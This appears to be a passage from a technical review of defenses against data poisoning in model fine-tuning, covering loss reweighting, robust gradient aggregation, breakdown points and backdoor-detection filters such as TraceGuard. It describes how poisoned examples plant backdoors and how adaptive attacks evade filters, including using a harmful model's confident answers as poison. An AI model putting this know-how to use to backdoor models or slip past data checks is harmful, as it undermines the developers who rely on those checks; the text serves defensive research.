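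A trainer also can't easily tell when to stop. Accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal a backdoor, and Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can improve a classifier even after it fits all its training data. Some recipes also call for long training. For long reasoning answers, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many epochs on a small dataset beat fewer epochs on a larger one with the same number of updates. The repetition brings a model closer to memorizing its examples, the point at which weights lose their effect. Pretraining is probably far from that point. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), an automatic rule set the loss weights for general knowledge and mathematics during a run of 30 billion tokens, and their ratio stayed near 1:2 or 1:3 after the initial warmup.

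In the simple model, training on a poisoned example for twenty epochs at weight 0.05 has the same effect as training on it for one epoch at full weight. A breakdown count applies to a stated training recipe, so a tolerance measured after one epoch may not hold after twenty.

### Weight decay and other losses

Weight decay pulls the parameters back a little at every step, so the margins can't grow forever. In the simplest case, the equation becomes u′ = w·e^(−u) − μu, and the margin settles where the two terms balance:

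| Strength of decay μ | Final probability at weight 1 | Final probability at weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 52% |

Weak decay gives the weights a permanent effect, but the model still learns most of the poison. Strong decay keeps the poisoned answer close to its initial 50%, but the model fits the clean data noticeably worse.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general version for very wide networks with squared loss. If training with decay still brings the loss below ε, the model's outputs differ from those of ordinary unweighted training by at most order √ε. The soft weights can therefore have a large effect only if decay makes the fit noticeably worse.

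Weight decay helped soft weights keep their effect in some experiments but not others. Byrd and Lipton found that decay restored some of the effect on images, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. On celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues found that weighting left worst-group accuracy at 41% under standard decay but raised it from 38% to 87% when decay was a thousand times as strong. Stronger decay didn't help BERT.

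Weight decay in current fine-tuning recipes is often tiny. Nguyen and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.1 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so each step shrinks the parameters by one part in a million. Over 20 epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of 16, the total shrinkage is about 0.1%, which can hardly preserve the effect of the soft weights.

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the usual loss and replace it with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/u, so that the final direction depends on the weights. On images of cats and dogs and on celebrity photographs, weighted training was up to nine percentage points more accurate with the new loss than with the usual one.

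This solves a different problem from poisoning. With the loss 1/u, the simplest case becomes u′ = w/u², and after long training a poisoned example at weight 0.01 has about 0.22 times the margin of one at full weight. The ratio no longer drifts toward 1, but both margins still grow without bound. The limit that Wang and colleagues derive also requires a positive margin on every training example, including any poisoned ones. Their loss can help when clean and poisoned examples would put the decision boundary in different places, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning an isolated trigger. They tested it only on images.

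### LoRA and Adam

The theory assumes that the model can fit all its training data, which a small LoRA update might not be able to do. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies an extreme case, in which the trainer changes only a network's last layer and has too few parameters to fit everything, so the weights keep their influence. But even a rank-4 LoRA update to a single large matrix can have nearly a hundred times as many parameters as a small fine-tuning set has examples (although the model has to fit every token of each answer). Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning lowered the loss on both harmful and harmless examples. LoRA therefore seems unlikely to stop the weights' effect from fading on small datasets. The BERT experiments don't settle this, because they trained the whole model rather than using LoRA.

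The proofs also assume plain gradient descent, whereas Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. If only poisoned examples affect a parameter, a weight of 0.01 shrinks the gradient and this measure by the same factor, so the step would stay the same length and the hundredfold delay would disappear. In practice, clean examples affect most of the same parameters, so the weight should keep much of its effect. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) argues that, when fine-tuning language models, the best weights at each step depend on the optimizer as well as the gradients. Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights fade under Adam too, but only on images, since their BERT test used plain gradient descent.

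### Weights recomputed during training

Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to weights that change during training. Their simplest proof is for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each input vector x_i to the parameters, and the weights change only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable set of parameters fits all the examples exactly, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero ends there. They checked this on six handwritten digits, where equal weights, class-balanced weights and weights that followed the loss all led to the same parameters.

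For linear classifiers, they proved that the maximum-margin result still holds when the weights change during training, as long as no example's weight approaches zero, the loss goes to zero, and the classifier's direction converges. The group weights of Sagawa and colleagues change during training, so their BERT result at convergence tests the claim on a language model.

The condition on the weights leaves defenders a way out. When the weight w(t) changes over time, the simplest case gives

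u = log(1 + ∫ w(t) dt),

so what matters is the total weight that an example receives over the whole run. If its weight starts at 0.01 and halves every epoch, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 0.02 epochs at full weight, however long training continues. If the weight falls only like 1/t, the total still grows without limit, though extremely slowly. A recomputed weight can therefore protect a model permanently if it falls fast enough.

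The Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antibody both compute their weights with a softmax, which sets no lower limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out lasting protection. But Antibody's weights on harmful examples can rise if the model starts to learn them. Nguyen and colleagues found that the loss on harmful examples remained high under Antibody, and that the harmful score on math problems stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs. The score rose significantly once the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴. This is consistent with the weights only delaying harmful learning, since 100 epochs is five times the default training time, while the higher learning rate amounts to ten times the default. But a high learning rate can also damage safety training in other ways, and Antibody's safety training slows harmful learning even without the weights. A cleaner test would hold the weight of the poisoned examples at 0.01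 and vary only the number of epochs.

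## Effects of model size and varied honest data

A defense that compares gradients has to distinguish poisoned examples from honest ones that are merely unusual. This gets harder as the honest gradients vary more, and a model with more parameters gives them more directions in which to vary. Several researchers have proved impossibility results based on these effects, some of which limit the tolerable fraction of poisoned data to far below one half. Their theorems mostly concern models simpler than language models, so we need to check whether the premises hold for language models before using the numbers.

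### How differences among honest gradients lower the breakdown point

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, studied training shared among n machines, called workers. At each step, every worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends the gradient to a server. An attacker controls f of the workers and can make them send anything. The server uses robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the gradients with an estimate that a minority of them can shift only by a limited amount. The goal is to minimize the average loss of the honest workers without knowing which ones they are.

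Let L_i be the loss of honest worker i, h the number of honest workers, and L_H their average loss. Allouah and colleagues assume that, for every setting θ of the parameters,

(1/h) Σ_i ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

The left side measures how much the honest gradients vary. G limits the variation at the honest optimum, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast the variation grows as the model moves away from that optimum.

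Even a tiny regression problem can have a B above zero, although earlier theory mostly assumed B = 0. Suppose two honest workers hold one example each, and their gradients at θ are θ and 0. The average is θ/2, and each gradient differs from it by θ/2. The variation, θ²/4, equals the square of the average gradient, so B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). Below that limit, the honest loss can still exceed its minimum by at least

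G²/(8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the honest loss. The last two columns give the second factor of this product:

| B | Breakdown point at most | Error factor at 5% attackers | At 9% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1/6 (16.7%) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1/11 (9.1%) | 0.11 | 9.0 |

B has little effect on the error when there are few attackers, but the error rises steeply close to the limit. With an ideal aggregation rule, training could succeed with any fraction of attackers up to 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues don't know of a rule that good, although several come within a constant factor of its accuracy.

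Allouah and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit. All four aggregation rules failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers. The theorem gives a limit of a quarter for B² = 2, but they could estimate B only roughly, so this isn't a precise test.

### The proof with three workers

The smallest case has three workers, one of them an attacker, and a single parameter θ. The workers' losses are

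½(θ − z)², θ²/(2K) and ½θ².

The second worker is honest, and its loss is very flat if K is large. If the third worker is the attacker, the honest optimum is zK/(K + 1), which is close to z. If the first worker is the attacker, the honest optimum is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so whatever it returns will be wrong by about z/2 or more in one of them.

The gradients of the first two workers are a = θ − z and b = θ/K. For two workers and B = 1, the condition on honest gradients simplifies to −ab ≤ G². The left side is θ(z − θ)/K, which is largest at θ = z/2, where it equals z²/(4K), so z can be as large as 2G√K. With G = 1, this bound is 20 for K = 100 and 200 for K = 10,000, and it grows without limit as K increases. One attacker in three can therefore cause an arbitrarily large error when B = 1, as the table shows.

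A smaller B prevents this by limiting K. At B = 0.5, the condition holds for large θ only if K is at most 3, so the second loss can't be very flat and z can't be very large.

The attacker in this proof sends only gradients that a plausible honest worker with a different loss would send. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that attackers in general can't be told apart from honest participants with outlying losses. A little trusted data could distinguish the two cases, but the theorem assumes none is available.

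The theorem also requires one algorithm to work for every set of honest losses that meets the condition. The error is finite for any particular K and grows without limit only because the proof uses progressively worse honest data. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the breakdown point of nearly one half for least trimmed squares, which applies to one fixed clean dataset. A trainer also has one fixed dataset, so the worst-case limit of 1/(2 + B²) may be far too pessimistic for it.

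### When a worker can stand for one example

The definition allows a worker to hold a single training example, which is the natural unit in fine-tuning. The three losses above are the squared losses ½(xθ − y)² of three regression examples. For K = 100, the pairs (x, y) are (1, 20), (0.1, 0) and (1, 0). The same proof therefore holds with one poisoned example in three, and the attacker doesn't need to control a machine.

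Single examples vary much more than averages over many examples, so B can be very large. Take linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs and no noise in the outputs. If the parameters are off by a vector δ, the gradient of one example is (δ·x)x. Its average is δ, and its variation around that average is (d + 1)‖δ‖², so B² = d + 1. If each worker averages τ examples, B² falls to (d + 1)/τ. With 99 inputs, this gives:

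| Examples per worker | B² | 1/(2 + B²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 49.8% |

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result of this kind in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. In regression, their counterpart of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so suitable robust aggregation can tolerate any share of attackers below one half if every honest worker has enough data. Lasting disagreements between honest workers, such as different correct slopes, contribute to G instead, so they add to the error but don't lower the breakdown point.

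A trainer could use this by treating each contractor as one worker and averaging the gradients of all that contractor's examples. The tolerance would then apply to the share of contractors who are attackers, no matter how many examples each submits. But Toso and colleagues assume that workers draw fresh examples at every step, and they leave fixed datasets to future work. Many fine-tuning recipes reuse the same examples for several epochs.

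Judging by the table, large models have a breakdown point close to zero when each worker holds one example, but training on real data can tolerate a much larger share of malicious workers. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest workers, each holding a single example, and three attackers, so 30% of the workers were malicious. Training with robust aggregation still succeeded against four known attacks.

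We can't easily estimate B for a language model from theory either. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² can be taken as 2L/μ − 1, where L is the highest curvature of any honest worker's loss. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives the slightly lower bound 2(L/μ − 1). If L/μ is 10, B² could be as high as 19 under the first bound or 18 under the second, and a B² that high gives a breakdown point of about 5%. A language model's loss isn't convex and is probably almost flat in many directions, which would put μ close to zero and make both bounds too large to be useful.

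### Why more parameters can help the attacker

The number of parameters doesn't appear in 1/(2 + B²), but it is central to a theorem by Hoang about linear and logistic regression. The training set contains H honest and P poisoned examples, and the model has D parameters. At each step, the trainer combines the examples' gradients by clipping them or taking their geometric median. If

D ≥ 169 H²/P², or equivalently P/H ≥ 13/√D,

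an attacker can choose any parameters α and write P examples that make α a stationary point. This is a point where the combined gradient is zero, so training stops if it gets there. For one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, about 1.7 million parameters are enough.

Honest gradients in a large model are nearly at right angles to each other. In linear regression, an example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector x, so it points along x or directly opposite. A random direction in D dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√D with any fixed direction, which is 0.1 for D = 100 and 0.001 for D = 1,000,000. Each honest example therefore pushes the model only slightly toward the correct parameters. The attacker can align all the poisoned gradients, so one poisoned example can offset about √D honest ones.

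For the geometric median, Hoang also gives the exact condition. If g_i is the gradient of honest example i at the target α, the attack is possible if and only if

‖Σ_i g_i/‖g_i‖‖ ≤ P.

Each honest example contributes a vector of length 1, and the attacker needs at least as many examples as the length of the sum of these vectors. For linear regression, the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each with the output that α predicts. These examples have zero gradient at α, and the geometric median stays at zero unless the length of the honest vectors' sum is greater than P. The attacker's inputs look normal, and the result doesn't depend on how the honest examples are labeled.

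Training may not reach a given stationary point. Each clipped gradient is still the gradient of a convex loss similar to Huber's, so gradient descent with small steps should reach a minimum. Hoang doesn't prove that training with the geometric median would reach α from a different starting point.

Hoang's experiments suggest that other aggregation rules are vulnerable too. In a simulated regression with 5,000 honest examples, a trimmed mean of each gradient coordinate performed very badly with just two poisoned examples. As the number of parameters rose, the error fell and then climbed, and the number of parameters that minimized the error was smaller with more poison. However, the simulated attacker sent very large gradients directly, which someone who can only write text may not be able to produce.

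It's still unknown whether the theorem extends to every robust aggregation rule. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) classifies the geometric median as a weak aggregator and Tukey's median as a strong one. However, computing Tukey's median exactly is impractical in high dimensions.

### The numbers for a LoRA fine-tune

Rank-8 LoRA on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of a model's 32 layers trains 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters per matrix. The total, D, is 4,194,304, so √D is 2,048. For the ratio of poisoned to honest examples, Hoang's formula gives P/H ≥ 13/2,048, or about 0.6%. Seven poisoned examples per thousand honest ones would then let an attacker choose the model.

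But the theorem also requires H ≥ 6,272 · D · ln D. For this D, that is about 400 billion honest examples, far more than any fine-tuning set. Hoang gives another version for smaller datasets, which requires

P ≥ 728 √(H ln D).

With H = 1,000, that is about 90,000 poisoned examples. A sharper inequality inside the proof reduces the number to about 9,800, which is still useless here because 1,000 poisoned examples always satisfy the exact condition, since a sum of 1,000 vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1,000. Even the sharper inequality gives a number below H only when H is above roughly 97,000 honest examples.

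So the theorem proves nothing new about a typical fine-tuning set, even if we treat the language model as linear. This doesn't make the model safe, because the proof's constants are very loose. We can get a better estimate from the exact condition. If ρ is the average cosine between pairs of honest gradients at the target, the length of their sum is exactly

√(H + H(H − 1)ρ).

The attacker therefore needs these numbers of poisoned examples, with the contamination fraction in brackets:

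| Average cosine ρ | 1,000 honest examples | 100,000 honest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 (3.1%) | 317 (0.3%) |
| 0.01 | 105 (9.5%) | 10,005 (9.1%) |
| 0.1 | 318 (24%) | 31,624 (24%) |
| 0.5 | 708 (41%) | 70,711 (41%) |
| 1 | 1,000 (50%) | 100,000 (50%) |

If honest gradients are unrelated, the attacker needs only about √H poisoned examples, so the tolerated fraction shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. If they are even slightly aligned, the tolerated fraction levels off at √ρ/(1 + √ρ). When they are fully aligned, it equals the classical limit of one half.

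These figures apply only to linear and logistic regression with the geometric median, but a trainer could also compute ρ at a harmful or backdoored language model to see how strongly the honest examples jointly oppose that model.

### Gradients that are not random directions

Hoang's theorem assumes that honest inputs are isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. A pretrained model has already learned features that many examples share, so its gradients are unlikely to be isotropic. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes the effectiveness of fine-tuning to its low "intrinsic dimensionality". If only a few directions matter, counting all 4.19 million parameters exaggerates the danger.

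Suppose the gradients are random but confined to k directions. In linear regression without noise, ρ is then about 0.64/k, so k = 64 gives a ρ of 0.01. With 1,000 honest examples, the attacker would need 105 poisoned examples instead of 32, which is better for the defender but still well below half of the dataset.

Uneven directions can also help the attacker. A backdoored model behaves normally on honest inputs, so if the pulls from honest examples cancel at the model that training without poison would have produced, they will nearly cancel at the backdoored model too. Very few poisoned examples may then be enough to keep the model backdoored, whatever D is. Honest data opposes harmful fine-tuning more strongly if it contains many refusals, because their gradients at the harmful model should point in similar directions.

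Liang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune BERT-large on six two-class tasks, including film-review sentiment, and varied the LoRA rank from 4 to 512. Higher ranks, which add trainable parameters, made the model more vulnerable to backdoors but less vulnerable to randomly flipped labels. On film reviews, accuracy with flipped labels dropped significantly when the rank was below about 16.

These results don't directly test Hoang's theorem, because the trainer didn't use robust aggregation. Hoang also expects label flips to be about √D times less harmful than attacks that choose the inputs. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for low ranks as for high ranks, which may explain some of the difference between ranks.

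Hoang informally extends the condition to neural networks. For a classifier with c possible labels, an example's gradient lies in a space of up to c dimensions, and the condition becomes roughly D ≥ cH²/P², ignoring constants and logarithms. A language model's labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, but if its last hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the gradient for one token has at most 4,096 independent directions. Using 4,096 for c multiplies the required P/H by 64. If the constant of 13 also carried over, the figure for the LoRA example would rise from 0.6% to about 41%, and answers with many tokens could push it higher.

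None of this is a proof, and Hoang expects real networks to become vulnerable only at larger values of D than the informal formula suggests. The attack also requires suitable poisoned examples to exist. In linear regression, the attacker can produce any gradient by choosing x and y. The attack on clipping requires matching a particular gradient, which may be impossible with text. The attack on the geometric median is easier to imitate, because it needs only examples that the target model already fits almost perfectly. An attacker could train a harmful model and use its most confident answers as poison. The theorem doesn't address whether fine-tuning would then move from the original model to the harmful one in a limited number of steps.

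### The argument that large models can't be both safe and accurate

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make the broadest claim. They argue that large models can't be both highly accurate and secure, because the models have vast numbers of parameters and learn from unverified text written by very different people. Training repeatedly averages gradients computed from this text, so they expect training a model securely to be at least as hard as estimating an average securely.

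Their lower bound on that estimation has a short proof. Suppose N people each supply a vector no longer than Δ, and f of them are attackers. N − f of the vectors are at −Δ along some line, and the other f are at +Δ. The f vectors at +Δ may be the attack. But they may also be honest, with the f attackers hidden among the others. The honest averages in these two cases are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any estimate must be wrong by at least

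fΔ/(N − f)

in one of them. With 1,000 people and 50 attackers, the honest average is either −Δ or about −0.89Δ, and the unavoidable error is about 0.05Δ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues account for the number of parameters, d, by assuming that Δ grows like √d, as the length of a vector does if each of its d coordinates has a typical size of 1. Under this assumption, for a model with a trillion parameters and one attacker per thousand people, the error is about 1,000 and its square is about a million.

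This step combines two situations. A vector with d random coordinates has a length of about √d, but spread over all d directions, whereas the proof requires a group of honest people whose vectors all lie far out in the same direction. In the trillion-parameter example, the variance in that direction would be about 4 billion, compared with 1 in any direction for random coordinates. If the trainer knows that honest data doesn't contain such a group, the variance filters described earlier can detect this kind of attack, and their error doesn't grow with d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that the difficulty of high-dimensional estimation doesn't come merely from the number of coordinates.

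The bound therefore depends mainly on how much honest people may differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues largely agree, since they call these differences the bottleneck and accept that training can be secured when most people are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. Their evidence for large differences comes from open-ended text, where, for example, honest people complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names. The premise that honest people differ widely is weaker in fine-tuning if the trainer has already decided what the model should do. A trainer who wants the model to refuse harmful questions doesn't have to average the views of people who disagree about refusing them.

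El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that one learning problem is simply to average the supplied vectors, so a method that is secure for every learning problem must solve that one too. This doesn't show that every model is as hard to secure as an average. They also rely on a proof that poisoned data can do as much damage as arbitrary false gradients, but it covers certain convex problems, including linear and logistic regression, and not language models.

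High dimension remains a practical obstacle for the better estimators, since SEVER's guarantee would require about 84 million examples for this LoRA model at 5% contamination.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples often works well, even though it would also seem bound to fail by the same standard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give σ√(d/m) as the typical error of an average over m clean gradients, which is about 65σ for the LoRA model and 1,000 examples. Either the gradients vary in far fewer than 4.19 million directions, or much of the error has little effect on the model's behavior. In both cases, a large error in the average gradient doesn't by itself show that the fine-tuned model is unsafe.

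## Poisoned examples that resemble clean ones

Each weighting rule gives an example a score, such as its loss, the entropy of its gradient or its agreement with trusted data, and turns that score into a weight. Unless poisoned and clean examples tend to get different scores, no way of turning scores into weights can reduce the poison's share of the total weight.

### Overlapping scores

Let f_c(s) and f_p(s) be the probability densities of the scores of clean and poisoned examples, and let w(s) be the weight that a rule gives to the score s. The ratio r in the formula for weighted contamination, εr / (εr + 1 − ε), is then

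r = ∫ w(s) f_p(s) ds / ∫ w(s) f_c(s) ds.

If the two densities are identical, r is 1 for every w, so the weighted contamination is ε on average. For example, if a filter keeps 200 examples from a dataset of 900 clean and 100 poisoned ones, about 20 of those it keeps will be poisoned, the same as if it had picked them at random. Having fewer poisoned examples may well stop a backdoor, but the trainer could get the same benefit by removing examples at random, without computing any scores.

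Usually the scores overlap only partly. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the poisoned scores have the same spread but a mean that is higher by d, and the cutoff removes the top tenth of the clean examples. The same dataset then gives:

| Gap d | Chance that a poisoned example outscores a clean one | Poisoned examples left | Contamination after filtering |
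|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 61 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 24 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 98% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.3 | 0.04% |

The second column is the AUROC, a common measure of how good a detector is. Even an AUROC of 92% leaves about a quarter of the poison in this example. At 76%, 61 poisoned examples remain, and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 50 to 90. A stricter cutoff removes more poison but also more clean examples. With d = 1, removing half of the clean examples leaves 16 poisoned ones and a contamination of 3.4%.

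Soft weights can't escape the overlap either. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, the average weights of clean and poisoned examples can differ by at most V, the total variation distance between the two score distributions. If the clean examples keep an average weight of κ, it follows that

r ≥ 1 − V/κ.

With V = 0.2 and κ = 0.9, r is at least 0.78, so no weighting by that score can reduce 10% contamination to below about 8%.

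A different score might separate the same examples much better. But the defender has to choose a score without knowing which examples are poisoned, and the attacker may know the choice.

### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no single score can separate every backdoor from clean data unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Robust statistics gets its guarantees from such assumptions, for example that clean data has limited variance in every direction. We have almost no formal description of what clean photographs look like, and clean text is surely no easier to describe.

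They support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. First, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these pictures was then more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Every altered training picture still showed a cat and had the correct label, and a clean collection could easily contain cats in hats.

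They also found a trigger that required no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10, pushing a classifier toward "deer". If a detector should flag the hats because the model relies on them, it should also flag the tennis balls, which the trainer wanted the model to learn.

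Whether a pattern is a backdoor depends on what the trainer wanted, and the dataset may not contain that information. For instance, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German, but a company might add the same examples to give its users a shortcut. This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, but it resembles the earlier construction in which an attacker makes two clean distributions identical.

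The argument is weaker for harmful fine-tuning without a trigger, because trusted refusals can supply the missing information.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for natural triggers. They drew a graph of which objects appear together in ImageNet and in Open Images, another large collection, and looked for objects that often appear alongside many others. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. They then gave the pictures containing the trigger object a wrong label. Models trained on these pictures behaved like models from earlier experiments in which researchers had taken photographs specially to include the triggers. The result shows that ordinary collections contain plenty of objects that could serve as triggers. This is a weaker claim than the hat and tennis ball examples support,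 because the labels here are wrong and only the trigger is natural.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by the assumption each one makes. Methods that look for outliers among a model's internal representations assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones there. Other methods assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, or that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean ones.

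A defense can fail badly when its assumption is wrong. In one test with 1.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the undefended model classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. Two defenses based on representations left this figure at about 20%, and a third raised it to 31%.

They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a trigger. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

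s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If there are p poisoned examples, the assumption is that the trigger is stronger at k = p/2 than any other feature with p examples. The assumption uses p/2 because strength is estimated by training models on random halves of the data, each of which contains about half of the poisoned examples.

An advantage of the assumption is that it is tied to the attack's success. Without poisoned examples, the model doesn't respond to the trigger as the attacker wants, so g(0) is low. A successful attack makes g(p) high, so the strength must be large somewhere between 0 and p. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's.

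But "somewhere in between" needn't be p/2, and in one of eight tests on CIFAR-10 it wasn't. In that test, 5% of the images were poisoned and half of the poison already had the full effect, so one more example changed almost nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates had an AUROC of 61%, compared with 97% or more in the other seven tests. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised it to 99%, but a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned wouldn't know which subset size to use.

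Those figures also come from a check that uses knowledge of which examples are poisoned. The actual detector has to search for them, and its AUROC ranged from 74% to 96%. Models retrained without the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the difficult test) still classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly in all eight tests, compared with 11–76% without a defense. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three points.

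The method required training 100,000 models for each test, which rules it out for language models unless someone finds an estimate that takes much less compute. It also removes a fixed share of the data. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so if the data were unpoisoned, the filter would delete examples of a feature the trainer probably wanted.

### The influence that poison needs

Poison can't resemble clean data in every respect, because it has to teach the model something that the clean data doesn't. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) starts from this observation and presents a filter for models trained on pairs of images and text.

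Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the planted behavior, and let κ be the increase in J that the attacker needs. They approximate the increase caused by the poison as

ΔJ = R + ε Σ_z I(z).

Here z runs over a set Z of patterns that several poisoned examples share, such as a trigger. I(z) combines how common the pattern is among the poisoned examples with how much those examples push the model toward the planted behavior. R is everything that the approximation leaves out. If |R| is smaller than κ, a successful attack must satisfy

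max_z I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε|Z|) > 0.

When poisoned examples are rarer, they need a stronger combined influence. For example, with κ = 0.5, |R| = 0.1 and two patterns, at least one pattern needs an influence of 20 when ε is 1%, but only 2 when ε is 10%.

They can push hard together only if their gradients point in similar directions instead of canceling. For a linear layer, if h_i is the layer's input for example i and δ_i is the gradient of the loss at its output, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

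(h_i · h_j)(δ_i · δ_j).

Two examples therefore reinforce each other when their representations are similar and they push the output the same way.

A defender can't compute I(z) without knowing which examples are poisoned, so TraceGuard uses pretrained encoders from other developers to find indirect signs of poisoning. It measures how often short pieces of text recur and whether examples with similar images also have similar text. It then ranks the examples in several ways and removes a group that stands out in more than one ranking, choosing the group's size from the data.

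Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. These averages give r = 0.016/0.946, or about 0.017. After retraining, the attack success rate or a similar measure was at most 1% for 13 of the attacks. The choice of which examples to remove mattered against the BadCLIP++ attack, whose success rate was 4% after TraceGuard's filtering and 89% after random removal of the same number of examples.

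### Where this reply fails

The derivation needs |R| to be smaller than κ, which may not hold. Adding up individual influences works best when the total effect is roughly proportional to the number of poisoned examples. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200. If the effect were proportional, 100 documents would have raised it by at least 80, but they didn't produce the rise of 50 that counted as success.

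An example can also have a strong influence on training that isn't detectable with an encoder that wasn't used in that training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the separation between poisoned and clean examples as an empirical prediction that the derivation doesn't guarantee. When they replaced TraceGuard's encoders, it caught 100% of the BadCLIP++ poison with one alternative and 1% with another.

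In the main test, BadCLIP++ poison made up only about 0.3% of the data, judging by the reported removal rates, and TraceGuard caught all of it. But when the data was resampled to vary the contamination, TraceGuard caught none of the poison at any of the four levels tested between 0 and 5%. Detection therefore depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the poison.

A defense can also detect most of the poison and still fail, because the examples it misses can be enough for the attack to work. TraceGuard detected 91% of the poison from another attack, ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate comparison, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to 1.6%.

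The most direct way to test the reply is to see whether an attacker who knows the defense can hide the poison without weakening the attack. Li and colleagues tried this with three attacks. One version of BadCLIP++ reduced the share of poison caught from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success without any defense from 87% to 8%, which is consistent with the reply. The results for a third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, were not. One adapted version reduced the share caught from 100% to 13%, while average success without a defense was 34%, compared with 26% for the original. After filtering, the adapted attack succeeded 16% of the time and the original less than 2%. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the apparent gain may be chance, but there is no sign that hiding the poison weakened the attack.

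Natural patterns also exert joint influence. On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of sources. Within that mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one collection of web images and 6% from another. As Khaddaj and colleagues described, a filter that finds influential patterns can't distinguish the ones an attacker added from natural ones. There is even less evidence for text-only fine-tuning, because every TraceGuard test used images paired with text.

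### What a test can establish

For a given defense and a stated limit on the damage, let ε_a be the smallest contamination fraction at which attack a pushes the model past the limit. The breakdown point is the minimum over all possible attacks:

ε* = min_a ε_a.

As with the breakdown count, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the breakdown point. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack might succeed. For example, if nine attacks fail at 50% and a tenth succeeds at 2%, the breakdown point is at most 2%. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every attack.

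Most tests use fixed attacks, which their designers developed without the defense in mind. An adaptive attack usually gives a tighter upper bound. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, show how large the difference can be. They studied linear classifiers protected by five common filters, which score examples by:

- distance from the average of their class
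- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- training loss
- distance from the main directions of the data
- distance from their nearest neighbors

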